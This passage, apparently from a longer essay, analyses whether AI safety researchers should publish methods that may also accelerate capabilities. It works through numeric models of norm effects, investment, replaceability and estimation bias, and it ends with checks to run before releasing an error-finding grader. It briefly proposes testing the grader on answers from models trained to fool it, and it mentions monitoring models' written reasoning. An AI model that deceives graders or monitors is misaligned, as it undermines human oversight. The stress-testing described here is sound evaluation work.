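When a researcher's example leads others to slow down, $s$ is negative. If 1% of the field slows down by 10%, the direct effect is cancelled. If 5% slow down by 20%, a month of safety progress is worth 1.09 months instead of 0.99. But refusing to do the work gives up its safety benefit, so with the starting values, refusing is better than doing the work only if the example slows the field by more than 9.9%. That is a large slowdown to expect from a refusal, though the threshold is lower if the work has little safety benefit.

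Credibility can also attract money. Let $i$ be the extra capability progress that this money buys:

$$1 - C(AB + ms + i)$$

Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2% to 5%. If progress rises half as fast as investment, that is 1% to 2.5% more progress, which offsets 10% to 25% of the safety benefit while the extra investment lasts. Most of this investment presumably came because people liked the product. If a tenth of it came because safety researchers made the company look trustworthy, their credibility offset 1% to 2.5% of the benefit, which is at least as much as the direct effect. Researchers hired with this money shouldn't also count towards $m$.

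Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, considered a similar effect on recruiting in the discussion under Ngo's 2026 essay *What just happened?*. A recruiter could tell candidates that by joining the company they would indirectly support safety work like Marks's, even if Marks thought the job itself was harmful. Marks found this argument sensible but decided against publicly dropping the "AI safety" label, preferring to speak about technical questions instead of disputes between groups. With the starting values, the effect would outweigh the safety work of a ten-person team if it drew into capabilities research about a hundred people who would otherwise have stayed out, but nobody seems to have counted how many it has drawn in.

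### Does it matter that many researchers reason alike?

Ngo recommends that researchers choose as if they were also deciding for many other people. Some people will copy them, and others who think the same way will probably make the same choice without having heard of them.

Having many similar projects makes it more important to decide correctly whether they are worth doing, but doesn't by itself change the answer. If one project has a net value of half a month of safety progress, a hundred like it are worth fifty months, and a net harm would be multiplied in the same way.

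The answer can be different for one team than for all teams combined if the harm and the benefit don't grow at the same rate with each release. Suppose safety teams at three companies could each release the same method. The first release brings capabilities forward by a month, which does as much harm as losing ten months of safety progress, and later releases do no further harm. Each team that releases the method gains two months of safety progress. If the other two teams are going ahead, each team can correctly conclude that its own release will gain two months and add no harm. But if all three release the method, the six months they gain are outweighed by harm equal to losing ten.

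If all three held back, they would avoid that loss. But if a fourth company was about to release the method anyway, the ten months would be lost whatever they did, so they might as well gain their six. The argument that someone else would do it is therefore good when that someone is outside the group, but not when everybody in the group is relying on it.

Ngo thinks safety researchers made this mistake with chatbots. He expects that ChatGPT's builders justified the launch by saying someone else would do it, though he doesn't clearly remember their reasons. The most likely rivals also employed researchers who said they were motivated by alignment. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and then led the work on Sparrow. Demis Hassabis later said he had expected Sparrow's method to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", so DeepMind might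 have been much slower without Irving. But Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, so people outside the group could probably have built a chatbot eventually.

Researchers who notice that they share a decision still need a way to act on it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, suggests pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed. In the example, each team could promise to hold back if the other two did, so no team would give up the benefit alone. The reply also warns against acting without enough supporters. If winning a dispute inside a company takes half of the staff, and only 5% share the concern, that 5% should probably spend their time persuading colleagues.

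### What should researchers do about effects they can't measure?

Christiano's estimate effectively sets $ms$ to zero. That is reasonable if the norm effect is as likely to be good as bad, and about as large either way. Nobody has measured the effect, but that alone doesn't justify setting it to zero, since B and C are guesses too.

Researchers can often do better by estimating how large the effect could plausibly be. A newcomer who spends a year on a paper might influence 20 AI researchers. Even if each of them worked 10% faster for a year, that would add the work of only two people, well below the limit of ten. If the famous team of ten might speed up 600 people by 2% to 30%, it would add the work of 12 to 180 researchers. The limit of about a hundred falls inside that range, so the team needs better evidence before deciding.

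This supports the advice of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who commented under *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* that newcomers worry far too much about the harm of publishing, and that the anxiety drives some of them out of the field. The post's author replied that a mistake could be irreversible. But as another commenter pointed out, almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, so the expected harm is what matters. A commenter who thinks alignment research may have sped up AI a great deal was also much more worried about established researchers than about beginners.

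The post originally suggested that researchers consider keeping a result private if publishing it would be good only when some almost unknowable factor turned out well. This rule is too strict, because nearly every interesting result meets that description. It also ignores the unknown effects of secrecy, such as the chance that people who never see the result might have used it to make AI safer.

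Marks and Ngo disagreed about whether anyone can make such estimates. Marks admitted to following much the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, and would want to change it if their work had made things worse. But Marks asked for a careful account of the benefits as well as the harms, since alignment research may, for example, have helped produce models that write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He applied this to his own side too, saying he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He based his case against these researchers on how they reasoned and whether they can be trusted with power.

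### Is a rule against capability work better than an estimate?

People who estimate the effects of their own work usually have a stake in the answer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano accepted that such people are likely to underestimate the risks of their work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the people who do it are those least worried about it. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* adds that safety researchers are biased towards speaking well of their field, their colleagues and possible employers.

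The second problem Christiano mentions would remain even if everyone were honest. Say that ten teams consider releasing a method whose true net value is −1. Each makes an unbiased estimate, but with a typical error of 2. Any one team has a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one team does so is

$$1 - 0.69^{10} \approx 0.98$$

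and one release is enough to make the method public.

Ngo's examples of what he sees as the first problem include OpenAI's work in 2021 on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman argued that this was alignment work because models that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. He also thinks people misused the overhang argument by assuming that, whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up, some other part would hold it back later. One commenter compared this kind of reasoning to accounting fraud, because people assume the good effects of their work wouldn't have happened without them but treat the bad effects as inevitable.

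But a project can turn out to help capabilities even if its original safety argument was sincere. Ngo was there for some of these events, but he can't say who was rationalising. Critics also make mistakes. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, then withdrew the claim when he saw more evidence.

Banning all capability work would avoid much of this, but it would also stop good projects. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed projects would each do one unit of good and the other 20 would each do ten units of harm. Allowing them all would give a net loss of 120 units, so a ban would be better. Reviewers who wrongly stop eight good projects keep 72 units of good, so they do better than a ban only if they approve at most seven harmful ones. If only five of the 100 projects were harmful and the other 95 were good, allowing them all would give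 a net gain of 45 units, and a ban would be a mistake.

A ban also needs a clear line between safety and capability work. Marks thinks no such line exists and that researchers do worse science when they avoid questions that look like capability work. For example, if they didn't try plain RLHF first, they couldn't tell whether an improvement in a debate experiment came from the debate or just from the human labels. About four years after the forum exchange, Ngo told Agrippa that Agrippa's position had been much closer to right than his own, but that both of them should have asked whether anyone could tell the two kinds of research apart well enough to decide whom to ostracise.

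Agrippa had also suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt only if they made specific commitments in advance, which doesn't require such a line. Agrippa's model was a cryptocurrency investment group whose members must donate everything they make above $2 million after tax. Ngo now proposes something similar, that researchers should say which beliefs a decision depends on, then acknowledge publicly when one turns out to be wrong or when they change their reasons.

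Rules like these seem better than a ban or private estimates. They let researchers consider the details of a method, but make it harder to replace a failed justification with a new one. They would work even better if someone with no stake in the project made the final estimate, though it isn't easy to find such a person who also understands the work.

Researchers who hold back can also get little credit for it. Jan Kulveit says his research group in Prague had several ideas in early 2023 for getting more out of language models and deliberately didn't write them up. The group got almost no credit for this and at the time struggled to raise money and keep staff. If funders reward only visible results, even honest researchers will learn more about the benefits of publishing than of restraint.

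### What could a researcher check before releasing a method?

The safety team with the error-finding grader from the start could test most parts of the estimate before publishing it.

- To measure the safety benefit, they could see whether reviewers catch more serious errors with the grader while the model that writes the answers stays the same. They should include answers from models trained to fool it.
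- To estimate the direct effect on capabilities, they could give the grader to one group of engineers and withhold it from another with the same skills and computing budget. After a month, they could compare the models that the two groups had built.
- To learn about replaceability, they could ask other teams in confidence how close they are to a similar grader and whether they would hold it back if everyone else did. The second answer separates people who share the decision from those who will go ahead regardless.
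- To estimate the norm effect, they could show outside researchers a description of the project, with the team's name on half of the copies, and ask whether it would change what they publish or work on. People often don't do what they say they will, so the team could then share the grader with a few groups and see what they had done six months later.
- To find out whether the grader would lend undeserved credibility, they could show a draft announcement to hospital buyers and ask what they think the team has tested. If many believe that it works on medical text, the team should correct the announcement or run that test.

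Before seeing the results, the team should write down what result would make it withhold the grader. If five people spent two years on an average safety project, the starting values would let them publish as long as they added no more than about 100 years of capabilities work by others. If the survey suggests that 200 to 600 researchers would speed up by 5% for two years, that adds 20 to 60 years of work, so the team could publish. If the upper estimate were 150 years, they could remove the instructions for using the grader in training and run the survey again.
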